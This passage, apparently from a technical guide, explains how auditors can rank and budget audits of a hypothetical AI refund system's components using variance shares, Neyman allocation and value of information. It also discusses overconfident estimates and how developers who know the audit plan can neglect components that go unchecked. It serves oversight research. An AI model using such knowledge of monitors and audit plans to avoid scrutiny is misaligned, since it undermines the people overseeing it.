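Suppose an auditor tests four versions of the automated check, and they miss 2%, 6%, 10% and 22% of harmful proposals, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. If the operator uses the third version, and it misses 100 of a sample of 1,000 real harmful proposals, the standard deviation of its estimated miss rate is only about 1 point. The differences between versions help in choosing a check, but they don't make this one's miss rate uncertain. Conversely, all four versions could miss exactly 10% of harmful proposals on an unrealistic test, even though nobody knows how any of them performs on real fraud.

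Variation between configurations becomes uncertainty when the auditor doesn't know which one is running. If a supplier switches between the four versions without notice, and each is equally likely to be in use, the auditor's uncertainty about the current miss rate has a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

The spread among tested versions also becomes uncertainty if the deployed version is new and untested but similar to them. The spread then suggests how far the new version might be from their average. This requires judging that the new version is typical of the group. The same scaffold had opposite effects on Opus and Llama, which is a reason to make the distribution wide.

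In either case, the auditor still has to connect test scores to real failure rates. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises researchers for inferring how an agent will behave from its underlying model's answers to written questions. The paper considers this a strong assumption without enough evidence, because an agent receives much longer and more complicated inputs than a questionnaire provides.

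One way to estimate a real failure rate from a test is to compare earlier test results with what happened in deployment. Suppose the refund system's check misses 80 of 1,000 harmful proposals in a test, or 8%. In similar systems, the ratio of the real miss rate to the test rate has averaged 1.25, with a standard deviation of 1.25. The estimate for F is then 0.08 × 1.25 = 0.10, with a squared ratio of standard deviation to mean of about 1, as in the running example. The limited size of the test adds only about 0.02 to that squared ratio. Testing another 10,000 artificial cases would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty, whereas a small sample of real fraud could reduce it a lot.

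The auditor must also connect the component's failures to harm from the whole system. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, did this for self-driving cars and for software that detects aircraft on a runway. They divided a component's possible errors into levels and used this formula:

Pr(system failure) = Σ Pr(system failure | error level k) × Pr(error level k)

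This is useful when later components can correct small errors but not large ones. For the refund system, the formula R = P × F × H + D makes the same connection more simply. Once each rate has a distribution that represents uncertainty about its value in the deployed version, the auditor can calculate Sobol indices or Shapley effects from the formula.

### Too little data on rare harms

Serious events are too rare for the auditor to use the simpler method of running the whole system and counting the harm. If a test of n tasks produces no harmful events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. A test of 10,000 tasks with no harmful events therefore rules out only rates above 300 per million, which is 60 times the expected value of R. To lower the limit to 5 per million, the auditor would need 600,000 tasks without a harmful event. If the true rate were 5 per million, a test that long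 would have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

Measuring a rate takes even more tasks than setting a limit on it. The relative error of a count is about one divided by its square root, so an auditor needs 100 events to estimate a rate to within about 10%. At 5 events per million tasks, that takes 20 million tasks. A crossed experiment with 12 combinations, like the one on τ-bench, would take 240 million.

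Splitting the risk into steps helps because a single step fails more often than all the steps together. An auditor can give the check 1,000 harmful proposals and expect about 100 misses. The live system would have to handle 5 million tasks to produce that many harmful proposals. But the test cases must resemble the proposals that cause serious harm. If most of the 1,000 are attempts to get an undeserved $20 refund, the results may be of little use for estimating how often the check would miss an attack that exposes the customer database.

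The connector's contribution is harder to estimate because its harm doesn't pass through any other component in the formula. If the connector handled 10,000 tasks without causing harm, the expected value of D would fall only from 1 to about 0.96 per million. The auditor could divide D into steps too, such as how often the model sends the connector a dangerous command and how often the receiving system carries it out. Each step could then be tested on a copy of the system with no real customers or money.

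## Turning the ranking into an audit budget

A component's share of the uncertainty isn't enough to decide how much to spend auditing it. Auditing the top-ranked component might cost ten times as much as auditing the next one, or it might establish a rate that wouldn't change what the operator does. Survey statisticians solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1930s, and their solution is a good starting point.

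### Dividing tests among groups of tasks

Suppose an AI system handles 9,000 routine tasks and 1,000 tool-using tasks a day, and evaluators can give any task a harm score from 0 to 1. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 among routine tasks and 0.4 among tool-using tasks. The auditor can run 1,000 tests and wants to estimate the average score across all tasks.

The estimate is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by their shares of the traffic. If group h has a share W, a standard deviation σ and n tests, the variance of the estimate is:

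Var = Σ Wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the exact reduction from one more test in a group, W²σ² / (n(n + 1)). For large n this is about W²σ² / n². If a test costs c, each unit of money therefore buys a reduction of W²σ² / (c n²). Whenever this figure is higher in one group than in another, the auditor can lower the variance by moving money to that group. At the best allocation the figure is the same everywhere, which gives:

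**nₕ ∝ Wₕ σₕ / √cₕ**

This rule is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Effort is proportional to size times spread, divided by the square root of the cost of one test. If all tests cost the same, the weights in the example are 9,000 × 0.05 = 450 and 1,000 × 0.4 = 400.

| Allocation | Routine tests | Tool-using tests | Variance of the estimate |
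|---|---|---|---|
| By size | 900 | 100 | 18.3 millionths |
| Neyman | 529 | 471 | 7.2 millionths |

The variance is about 2.5 times lower than if the auditor had allocated the same number of tests by size. Allocating by size would take about 2,500 tests to reach the same variance.

Now suppose a tool-using test costs four times as much as a routine one, and the budget would pay for 1,000 routine tests. The rule gives 360 routine tests and 160 tool-using tests. The auditor runs fewer of the expensive tests than before but spends a larger share of the budget on them, 64% instead of 47%.

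Neyman's rule assumes a fixed budget and a single average to estimate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) considers evaluators who check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the answer is clear. If they also want a separate guarantee for each group, the best allocation is roughly proportional to size times spread raised to the power of two thirds. In the example, this changes the split only slightly, to about 520 and 480.

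Requiring a separate guarantee for each group can add far more tests than dividing the tests among groups slightly wrong. Hait replayed benchmark data covering 57 school and university subjects to measure how many tests it takes to tell which of two language models is better. One overall answer took a median of 305 tests, while a separate interval for every subject took 30,385 even with the best allocation. Hait points out that more efficient methods exist for combining groups, so the gap is partly due to a conservative method. Still, auditors should decide before testing whether they need claims about each group or only about the whole system.

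### Smaller gains on real benchmarks

The gain in the example is large because one group's spread is eight times the other's. Real groups often differ less. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried to estimate a model's score on a benchmark when experts could mark only a few of its answers. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times, then grouped the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varied. On a benchmark of 3,000 academic questions, they compared several ways to divide the same number of tests:

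| Allocation | Squared error, relative to uniform random sampling |
|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 91.4% |
| Size and estimated spread | 83.7% |
| Size and true spread | 82.8% |

These are averages over budgets of 50 to 800 questions, for one pair of models. Taking spread into account cut the squared error by about 8% compared with allocating by size, and the estimated spreads worked almost as well as the true ones. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer marked questions than random sampling to reach the same precision, a modest reduction that still matters when experts do the marking.

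Liu and colleagues also use their estimates cautiously. They add 0.75 to each estimated spread, which is at most 0.5, so no group's weight per question can be more than about 1.7 times another's. An auditor who used rough estimates of spread without this adjustment could do much worse.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, suggest getting the estimates by first running a few tests on every item, then using the measured spreads to divide the remaining budget. This can go wrong when failures are rare, as they often are. If a component fails on 2% of cases, five tests have a 90% chance of showing no failures. The measured spread is then zero, so the formula assigns no further tests and nobody discovers the mistake.

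Morikawa and colleagues measured how bad this can get. They used a program that classifies online comments and divided the comments into five groups by the program's confidence. Its error rate ranged from 31% in the least confident group to 2% in the most confident. With 2,000 labelled comments, a rule that always relied on its current estimates had 33.6 times the squared error of the ideal allocation. It gave 1,506 labels to the least confident group, where the ideal was 703. A two-step rule had 15.7 times the squared error of the ideal allocation, but giving every group the same number of labels had only 1.2 times.

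The paper's own method, TS-Neyman, came within 8% of the ideal. Before each test, it randomly draws a plausible spread for each group from a distribution that reflects the uncertainty about that spread. It then tests the group where one more label would help most if those draws were correct. A group with few tests has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets a high draw and is tested again. In simulations with smoothly varying scores, trusting the estimates did little harm once each group had five starting tests, but serious failures of AI components are closer to the difficult case.

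The same mistake can happen with components. The connector's failure rate might look well established only because the engineer who estimated it has never seen it fail. Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum quota for every group, partly because minimising the error of one average may neglect a small group that matters for safety. An auditor can likewise run a short test on every component, and can also reserve some audits for randomly chosen components.

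### Components are not groups of tasks

When Neyman's rule is applied to components, "size" becomes the slope of R, which is how much R rises per unit increase in the component's failure rate, and the spread becomes the standard deviation of that rate. The automated check in the refund system has a slope of 40 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Their product is 4, the square root of the 16 units of variance that the check explains by itself. The product is 2 for the model, 2.8 for the reviewer and 2 for the connector.

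Suppose the remaining variance from each component is inversely proportional to the weeks spent auditing it, just as the variance of a survey estimate is inversely proportional to sample size. If we ignore interactions and every week costs the same, the check should get 37% of the time, the reviewer 26%, and the model and the connector 18% each. The check has four times the model's first-order index but gets only twice the time, because each additional week on a component reduces its variance by less than the week before. Dividing the budget in proportion to first-order indices would therefore concentrate it too much.

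This works reasonably well for tests that an auditor can buy one at a time, such as replayed customer requests, but badly for deep audits. In a deep audit, the auditor may have to negotiate access, sign agreements and find an expert who understands the component before learning anything. Spending 18% of a deep audit's cost on the model might pay only for the negotiations.

Audit findings also don't average out as they do in a survey, where a few unusually harmful tasks in the sample tend to be balanced by unusually harmless ones. If an audit finds that the connector lets anyone issue refunds, a reassuring audit of the reviewers doesn't offset that finding. Audits also make each other more useful when the estimates are independent, and often less useful when they are dependent. And an audit may find a type of failure that the formula left out, so the auditor has to change the formula as well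 as the numbers in it.

Checking each item more thoroughly can make an audit less accurate, because it leaves budget for fewer items. *DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems that write programs for designing mechanical parts. A program may draw the right part at first but break when someone changes a dimension, so each task came with 16 such changes. On a fixed budget, checking all 16 instead of 4 raised the squared error of one system's estimated failure rate by 69%, because the budget then covered only 48 programs instead of 184. For another system, the same change reduced the error by 58%. Generating a new program used as much of the budget as a single check for the first system, but 16 times as much for the second, so extra checks were a much better use of the budget for the second.

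More checks on a program reduce only the uncertainty about that program, not the uncertainty that comes from differences between programs or tasks. Similarly, an auditor who spends a month watching one of the refund system's reviewers will learn a lot about that reviewer but little about H, which depends on all the reviewers.

Yang and colleagues used trial measurements of variance and cost to predict whether deeper checking would help, and were right in 19 of 20 comparisons. But a full trial cost 2 to 5.7 times as much as the evaluation it was meant to improve, so it would make sense only if the auditor could reuse the results many times. On average, their tailored allocations also did slightly worse than always checking all 16 changes.

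### What an audit can reduce, and what it costs

A first-order index assumes that the audit establishes a rate exactly. To correct for this, the auditor estimates what fraction of the variance in that rate the evidence would explain, multiplies the index by that fraction, and divides the result by the cost of the audit. The table shows this calculation for the version of the refund system with independent estimates, using invented fractions and costs.

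| Component | Variance a perfect audit removes | Fraction a real audit explains | Variance a real audit removes | Cost in expert-weeks | Variance removed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, model | 4 | 50% | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| F, automated check | 16 | 50% | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| H, human reviewer | 8 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| D, tool connector | 4 | 75% | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

The reviewer now comes first and the connector second, ahead of the check. The auditor can test reviewers cheaply by slipping known frauds into their queue, but the company that makes the check might allow only limited access to it.

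Because each audit must be done in full or not at all, the auditor can't simply work down the last column. Suppose 14 expert-weeks are available. The two best audits by this measure are the reviewer and the connector, which take 7 weeks and remove 9 units of variance. The remaining 7 weeks aren't enough for either of the others. Auditing the reviewer and the check would use all 14 weeks and remove 17 units, including 3 from their interaction. With four components there are only 16 possible combinations, so the auditor can calculate how much variance each would remove and choose the one that removes the most within the budget.

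The fraction explained is often the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on how closely the audit's tests resemble real use and how long the findings will last. If the supplier updates the check every month, a precise miss rate for November explains only part of the uncertainty about December. In that case, it may be better to negotiate for notice of updates, or to build a test that someone can repeat after each one.

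### Information that changes a decision

An audit can reduce variance a lot at low cost and still be worthless. If the operator would keep running the refund system whatever the audit found, the audit can't prevent any harm. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it, so it is zero when no possible finding would change the decision.

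Suppose the operator will stop the refund system if the expected value of R exceeds 10. This limit implies that losing the service would be as bad as 10 serious events per million tasks. The expected value of R is now 5, so the system keeps running. If an audit reveals a rate X that raises the expected value above 10, the operator will stop and save the difference. The value of learning X is therefore:

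**Value = E[max(E[R | X] − 10, 0)]**

For the automated check, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The expected value of R given F is 40F + 1. This exceeds 10 if F is above 0.225.
2. F has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a squared ratio of 1. The chance that it exceeds 0.225 is about 8.2%.
3. When F does exceed 0.225, it averages about 0.351, so the expected value of R averages 40 × 0.351 + 1, or about 15.
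4. Stopping then saves an average of 5 events per million tasks. Multiplying by the 8.2% chance gives 0.41.

The table shows the results for the check and the values for the other components, which are found by the same steps. All the values are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Component | Operator stops if the rate exceeds | Chance of this | Average expected R in these cases | Value of perfect knowledge (events per million tasks) |
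|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, model | 450 per million | 2.5% | 11.9 | 0.05 |
| F, automated check | 0.225 | 8.2% | 15.0 | 0.41 |
| H, human reviewer | 0.45 | 5.6% | 13.2 | 0.18 |
| D, tool connector | 6 per million | 2.0% | 14.7 | 0.10 |

The model and the connector have the same first-order index, 8.3%, but learning about the connector is worth twice as much. Findings about either one are about equally likely to change the decision. However, the connector's rate has a longer tail, so when it is bad enough to justify stopping the system, it usually puts R far above the limit of 10. A bad finding about the model would typically put R only slightly above 10, where the operator gains little by stopping.

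Imperfect evidence can reduce an audit's value proportionally more than it reduces the expected fall in variance. If the evidence explained half the variance of F, the expected fall in the variance of R would be half as large, but the audit's value would drop from 0.41 to 0.18, because moderately informative evidence rarely moves the estimate far enough to cross the limit.

To compare a value with an audit's price, the auditor needs to know how many tasks the system handles and what a serious event costs. If the refund system handles 20 million tasks a year and each serious event costs $50,000, a value of 0.41 is worth about $410,000 a year. At the same rates, perfect knowledge of the connector is worth about $100,000 and of the model about $50,000. If every audit cost $150,000, only the check and the reviewer would be worth auditing on their own.

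Sometimes it is easy to see that an audit's information is worth more than the audit costs. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) studies how to divide work among language models with different prices, and argues that better measurement matters only if it changes which model does the work. In its calculation, a randomized audit of the models' quality cost about $2.39, while the missing information was worth roughly $35,000. Deep expert audits cost far more than automated sampling, so the auditor usually has to calculate whether the information is worth the cost.

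### The need for an agreed limit

Borgonovo and Cillo recommend this approach because standard importance measures don't show whether a decision would change. They tried it on a model of a coolant accident in a test reactor, with 48 possible events. When they set the acceptable risk below the estimated risk, so that the design was rejected, only the failure of a particular pump could reverse the decision. All the other events had a value of zero, though the standard measures rated some of them as significant. When they set the acceptable risk at a tenth of the estimated risk, no single event could reverse the decision, but a group of ten could.

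Borgonovo and Cillo argue that calculating the value of information for a yes-or-no decision with a fixed limit doesn't require a detailed account of anyone's preferences. Anyone who would rather not have an accident can use the same calculation, provided they accept the limit. They are replying to the usual objection that the value of information depends on the decision-maker's preferences, which is a problem in a large organisation, where several people may share the decision or nobody may know yet who will make it.

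This reduces the problem, but people still have to agree on the limit, and their choice can affect the ranking. The table shows the value of perfect knowledge in the refund system under three limits.

| Component | Limit of 6 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, model | 0.43 | 0.05 | less than 0.01 |
| F, automated check | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| H, human reviewer | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
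| D, tool connector | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Auditing the model is worth more than auditing the connector if the limit is 6, but almost nothing if the limit is 15. The check ranks first in all three cases, so people who disagree about the limit could still agree on what to audit first.

An operator could also avoid an audit by claiming to tolerate so much harm that no finding would matter. The operator should therefore commit to a limit before anyone calculates the values, ideally with a regulator or another outside party. Without a credible limit, ranking by variance is safer because it doesn't depend on what the operator says it would do.

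The decision rule in the example is also too simple. A real operator could respond to a bad finding by adding a second reviewer or restricting the connector. These options cost less than stopping the whole system, so they make information more valuable. Borgonovo and Cillo themselves prefer risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve in an existing facility.

### One audit at a time

An auditor who plans every audit in advance can't use the first audit's findings to choose the second. Suppose the auditor examines the check first. The table shows what perfect knowledge of each remaining component would be worth after each of two possible findings, with the limit at 10.

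| Next audit | Before any audit | After finding that F is 0.05 | After finding that F is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, model | 0.05 | less than 0.01 | 1.14 |
| H, human reviewer | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.66 |
| D, tool connector | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

If the check misses only 5% of harmful proposals, the expected value of R falls to 3, and very little could push it above 10. The connector becomes the best remaining candidate, but auditing it is worth 0.07, which doesn't justify spending $150,000. If the check misses 20%, the expected value is 9 and the decision is close, so auditing the reviewers is worth nine times as much as before. If the check misses 30%, the expected value is 13 and the operator should stop. Auditing the reviewers would still be worth about 1.4, because they might be good enough to justify restarting.

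The sequence is therefore:

1. Estimate the value of each audit the team could do, allowing for imperfect evidence, and subtract its cost.
2. Carry out the audit with the largest net value.
3. Update the distribution for that component, along with any others whose estimates depend on it, and correct the formula if the audit found a new path to harm.
4. Recalculate the values of the remaining audits.
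5. Stop when the next audit would cost more than it is worth.

Before stopping, the auditor should calculate the value of pairs of audits, and of larger groups if there are few enough components. Two audits can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone, as with the two services that cause harm only if their data formats differ.

Cheap tests should usually come before a deep audit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, 2026). They start from European Union law, which requires regulators' demands to be proportionate. An evaluation must be suitable, meaning it provides a minimum of useful information about the risk, and necessary, meaning no less burdensome evaluation would be equally effective. Its burden must also not clearly outweigh its benefit.

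They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The cheapest test points the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, so the evaluators can stop there. Success is only weak evidence of danger, because real attackers don't get such hints, so the evaluators then need one of the more realistic and expensive tests. For the refund system's check, an easy test is more useful for revealing a problem than for ruling one out. If the check misses crude forgeries, the operator already knows enough to repair it, but catching them is little evidence that it would catch good ones.

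Mougan and colleagues would stop evaluating once evaluators have enough confidence in their estimate of the risk, and they give this confidence extra weight because EU law also requires precaution. The value-of-information rule can let an auditor stop earlier. After finding that F is 0.05, an auditor following it would leave the connector unaudited, even though the connector's rate could still plausibly be several times its average. A regulator might reasonably insist on the audit anyway, especially if the people who would be harmed had no say in setting the limit. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method yet for weighing an evaluation's information against its burden, and that the final choice requires a value judgement.

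## Checking whether the ranking can be trusted

An auditor can calculate every share correctly and still examine the wrong component, because the shares depend on guessed distributions. Before relying on a ranking, the auditor should vary those guesses and work out how uncertain each component's position is. Later, the auditor can compare the ranking with what audits and incidents reveal. The auditor can also check whether people who know about the ranking have changed their behaviour, and whether the system has changed enough to make the ranking out of date.

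### Varying the assumed distributions

The distribution for the tool connector's harm, D, is based on an engineer's answers to two questions, and its standard deviation is twice its mean. If the standard deviation should instead be five times the mean, the variance of D is 25 instead of 4, and the variance of R rises from 48 to 69 in the version with independent estimates.

| Component | Shapley effect if D's ratio is 2 | Shapley effect if D's ratio is 5 |
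|---|---|---|
| P, model | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| F, automated check | 47.2% | 32.9% |
| H, human reviewer | 28.5% | 19.8% |
| D, tool connector | 8.3% | 36.2% |

The connector moves from last place to first, although its average rate is the same and nobody has learned anything about the other three components. It had ranked last only because someone was confident about its rate.

The engineer might not notice the difference between the two distributions. Both have a mean of 1, and D has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.6 in one and 3.8 in the other. They differ more in the extreme tail, where D has a 1% chance of exceeding about 8.5 in one and 13 in the other, but few people have a reliable sense of what happens one time in a hundred.

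Calculating the ratio at which the ranking changes is therefore more useful than arguing about which ratio is right. The connector's first-order index equals the check's when the ratio is 4, and its Shapley effect overtakes the check's at about 4.8. The auditor can then ask whether anyone has evidence that rules out a distribution that wide. If nobody does, there is little reason to trust the connector's low rank.

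A change in the ranking doesn't always change the first audit. If the operator would stop the system when the expected value of R exceeds 10, a ratio of 5 raises the value of perfect knowledge of the connector from 0.10 to 0.29 events per million tasks. The connector then ranks above the reviewer (0.18) but still below the check (0.41).

If a system is slow to run, the auditor can reuse one set of simulations to test the ranking under different assumptions about the input distributions. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) describes drawing one sample from a mixture of the plausible distributions, then reweighting it to calculate the indices under each.

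In the most extreme case, the analyst assumes a component can't fail. Its share is then zero whatever the other figures are, so it disappears from the ranking. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticised nuclear risk assessments for treating reactor pressure vessels as fail-proof, even though embrittlement had forced one plant to shut down. An auditor should search the formula for any rate set to zero or fixed at a single value.

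### Overconfident experts

Experts often give ranges that are too narrow. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews research on this and reports that experts judge their own accuracy well in some occupations and very badly in others. Experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their errors, as expert bridge players do after every hand. An engineer who maintains a tool connector gets little such feedback, because serious events are rare and some go unnoticed.

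An auditor can test experts' calibration by asking them questions whose answers the auditor already knows, which for the refund system could be about the results of earlier tests. If an expert gives a 90% range for each of 20 answers, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true answer. A well-calibrated expert would still get 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, so 20 questions can expose severe overconfidence but not a mild case.

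Mild overconfidence can still change the ranking. Suppose the engineer's 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time. D then has a 10% chance of exceeding 3.6 instead of 5%. If the median stays at 0.45, the mean of D rises from 1 to about 1.7 and its variance from 4 to about 36. The connector then accounts for 45% of the variance of R.

If all four distributions were too narrow to the same degree, correcting them would leave the ranking unchanged, with the check at 44% and the connector at 11%. But it would raise the expected value of R from 5 to about 7.8, and its variance to about 330. Overconfidence that everyone shares can therefore make the estimate of total risk too low without changing the ranking.

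Cooke's method uses calibration questions to decide how much weight each expert gets. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) applied this method, so the experts who were most accurate and informative about past price changes contributed most to its final estimates. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a comparison of 45 cases. Cooke's method scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them and was the best of three approaches in 27. But the comparison scored each approach with the same formula that Cooke's method uses to set the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method.

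*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a different score on a database of 45 studies with more than 7,000 expert distributions. Its method of combining expert judgments usually beat a randomly chosen expert, equal weights and Cooke's method, with the largest advantage over the single expert. The evidence for consulting several people is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of weighting them. The estimate for the refund system's connector comes from one engineer, so getting a second opinion would be an easy improvement.

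### Intervals on ranks

Even without overconfidence, limited data make a component's rank uncertain. Suppose the auditor estimated the spread of D from the failure rates of ten comparable connectors. With so few rates, the 95% interval for the ratio of standard deviation to mean would run from about 1.1 to 15. With the mean still at 1, the connector's share of the variance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 83%, so it could rank last or first.

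The auditor can put intervals on ranks by *resampling* the evidence. A computer draws a new set of test cases and failure records from the original set, with repeats allowed, then recalculates every distribution and share. After about a thousand repetitions, the auditor can report the middle 95% of the ranks each component received.

Unfortunately, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow when components are tied or nearly tied, according to *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022). The new samples come from the original data, so a component that leads by luck in those data will usually lead in the new samples too. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against ranking institutions this way because the differences between them tend to be small.

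A safer method is to put intervals on the differences between components, wide enough that all of them are likely to be right at once. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) does this to rank political parties, and *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a similar construction. If the whole interval for a difference is above zero, the first component ranks above the second. Otherwise, the data don't settle their order. With n components:

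- Best possible rank = 1 + the number of components that are clearly above it
- Worst possible rank = n − the number of components that are clearly below it

Suppose the data show only that the check has a larger share than either the model or the connector. The check's rank is then 1 or 2, the reviewer's is anywhere from 1 to 4, and the model and the connector are each between 2 and 4. This justifies auditing the check before the model, but doesn't settle whether the check or the reviewer should come first.

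The auditor should treat components whose order is unresolved as tied and choose between them by cost or access, or draw lots. Listing them as first, second and third will encourage readers to see differences that may not exist. The intervals cover only errors from limited data, not errors from unrealistic test cases.

### Comparing old rankings with later findings

Once some audits are complete, the auditor can compare how much they changed the estimate of R with how much the ranking predicted. If an audit of the check is perfect, the squared change in the expected value of R should average 16, which is the variance that F explains by itself. For the connector, it should average 4. Suppose an audit of the connector finds that D is 6. The expected value of R rises by 5, so the squared change is 25, about six times the prediction. D had only a 2% chance of being that high under the assumed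 distribution, so the auditor should suspect that the distribution was too narrow.

One audit can't show whether the ranking can be trusted, but the auditor can combine the results of many. For each audit, the auditor divides the squared change in the risk estimate by the squared change that was predicted. The average of these ratios should be close to 1. If it is much higher for low-ranked components, the ranking underrates them. The auditor can discover this only by auditing some of those components or by waiting for them to cause an incident.

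Data from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of accounting firms that audit listed companies, allow a rough version of this comparison. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it reviews because they seem risky, and some at random. Its reports show how many of the audits with serious deficiencies came from the risk-based selections. The table pools figures from the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026). Deloitte's count for 2024 comes from the 14% deficiency rate in the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

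| Inspection year | Deficient audits among risk-based selections | Deficient audits among other selections |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 of 128 (30%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| 2024 | 38 of 144 (26%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |
| 2025 | 14 of 144 (10%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| Total | 91 of 416 (22%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |

The risk-based selections were deficient about two and a half times as often as the "other selections", so the regulator's judgement of risk seems to have some predictive value. But the other selections include a few made by a team that looks at emerging topics. If all ten deficient audits in this group in 2023 were among the 30 random selections, the random selections were deficient slightly more often that year than the risk-based ones. Inspectors may also look harder at an audit that they expect to be bad. PCAOB's *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* warns that the audits it reviews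 aren't a representative sample.

The standard for a deficiency can change too. Among the four largest firms, the deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the probability of such a fall by chance alone is about 1 in 14,000. It suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that the regulator has become more lenient after changes to its board and cuts to its budget. Comparing the two groups within the same year avoids much of this problem. An auditor of AI systems should likewise keep the definition of a serious finding fixed, or compare only components that the same team examined at about the same time.

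Nuclear engineers compare their risk models with incidents, but mostly to find what the models omit. Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, reviewed ten incidents, mostly involving floods and storms. In 1999, waves overtopped a dyke at the Blayais plant in France and flooded two reactor units, disabling safety pumps. Most risk analysts apparently paid the flood little attention until a tsunami caused the Fukushima accidents in 2011, so for over a decade it didn't change their priorities. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider nuclear risk models weakest at estimating the overall level of risk, and recommend using statistics from past experience alongside them.

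NASA had a similar surprise in 2005, two years after it lost the shuttle Columbia to damage from falling foam. On the next mission, a half-kilogram piece of foam came off the fuel tank. It missed the shuttle, but SpaceNews (2005) reports that this foam loss wasn't among the top risks managers had expected. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme's manager, said, "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss". When people think they understand a component, they give it a narrow distribution, so it receives a low share of the uncertainty.

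There seem to be no published comparisons of AI system component rankings with later audit findings or incidents. An operator could start collecting this evidence by saving each ranking with its date, distributions and predictions before the audits begin.

### Developers who know what the auditor will examine

So far, we have assumed that the failure rates don't depend on the audit plan, but they might. If a developer knows that the auditor always examines the check and never the connector, the developer can move staff from the connector to the check, or let the model do more through the connector. Extra care with the check is welcome, but neglecting the connector is harmful because nobody will examine it.

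*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an auditor can examine one of several targets and announces the probability of examining each. The other player sees these probabilities and attacks the target with the best expected payoff. The paper assumes that the probabilities are public because security should depend on keeping only the result of the draw secret, not the method.

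Suppose a developer can save money by neglecting either the check or the connector, and the auditor has time to examine only one. These figures are invented:

| Neglected component | Developer's gain if the auditor examines the other one | Developer's loss if the auditor examines this one |
|---|---|---|
| F, automated check | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| D, tool connector | $200,000 | $200,000 |

If the auditor examines the check with probability p, the developer's expected gain in thousands of dollars is:

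- from neglecting the check: 400(1 − p) − 200p = 400 − 600p
- from neglecting the connector: 200p − 200(1 − p) = 400p − 200

The two are equal when p is 0.6. The next table shows what happens at this probability and others.

| Chance of auditing the check | Gain from neglecting the check | Gain from neglecting the connector | Developer neglects | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$200,000 | $200,000 | Connector | 0% |
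| 85% | −$110,000 | $140,000 | Connector | 15% |
| Just under 60% | $40,000 | $40,000 | Check | 60% |
| 50% | $100,000 | $0 | Check | 50% |

Always examining the top-ranked component is the worst of these plans. The 85% plan, which sets the probabilities in proportion to the two Shapley effects (47.2% and 8.3%), is nearly as bad. The best plan chooses at random but gives the check a higher chance of an audit, because the check is more tempting to neglect. Blocki and colleagues prove that the same pattern generally holds with more targets. At the best solution, each target is either exactly as attractive to the attacker as the one under attack, or so unattractive that the auditor can ignore it.

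The example treats neglect of either component as equally harmful. If undetected neglect of the check did twice as much harm, the auditor should examine the check slightly more than 60% of the time, so that a developer who neglects one component would choose the connector. The ranking therefore still matters, but it isn't enough to set the audit probabilities.

The developer still gains $40,000 under the best plan. To make neglect unprofitable, the chance of auditing each component must be at least gain / (gain + loss). That is 67% for the check and 50% for the connector, which add up to more than 100%, so one audit is not enough. If the loss rose to $300,000, the figures would be 57% and 40%, and one audit would be enough. Blocki and colleagues caution that punishment also does harm, such as creating a fearful workplace.

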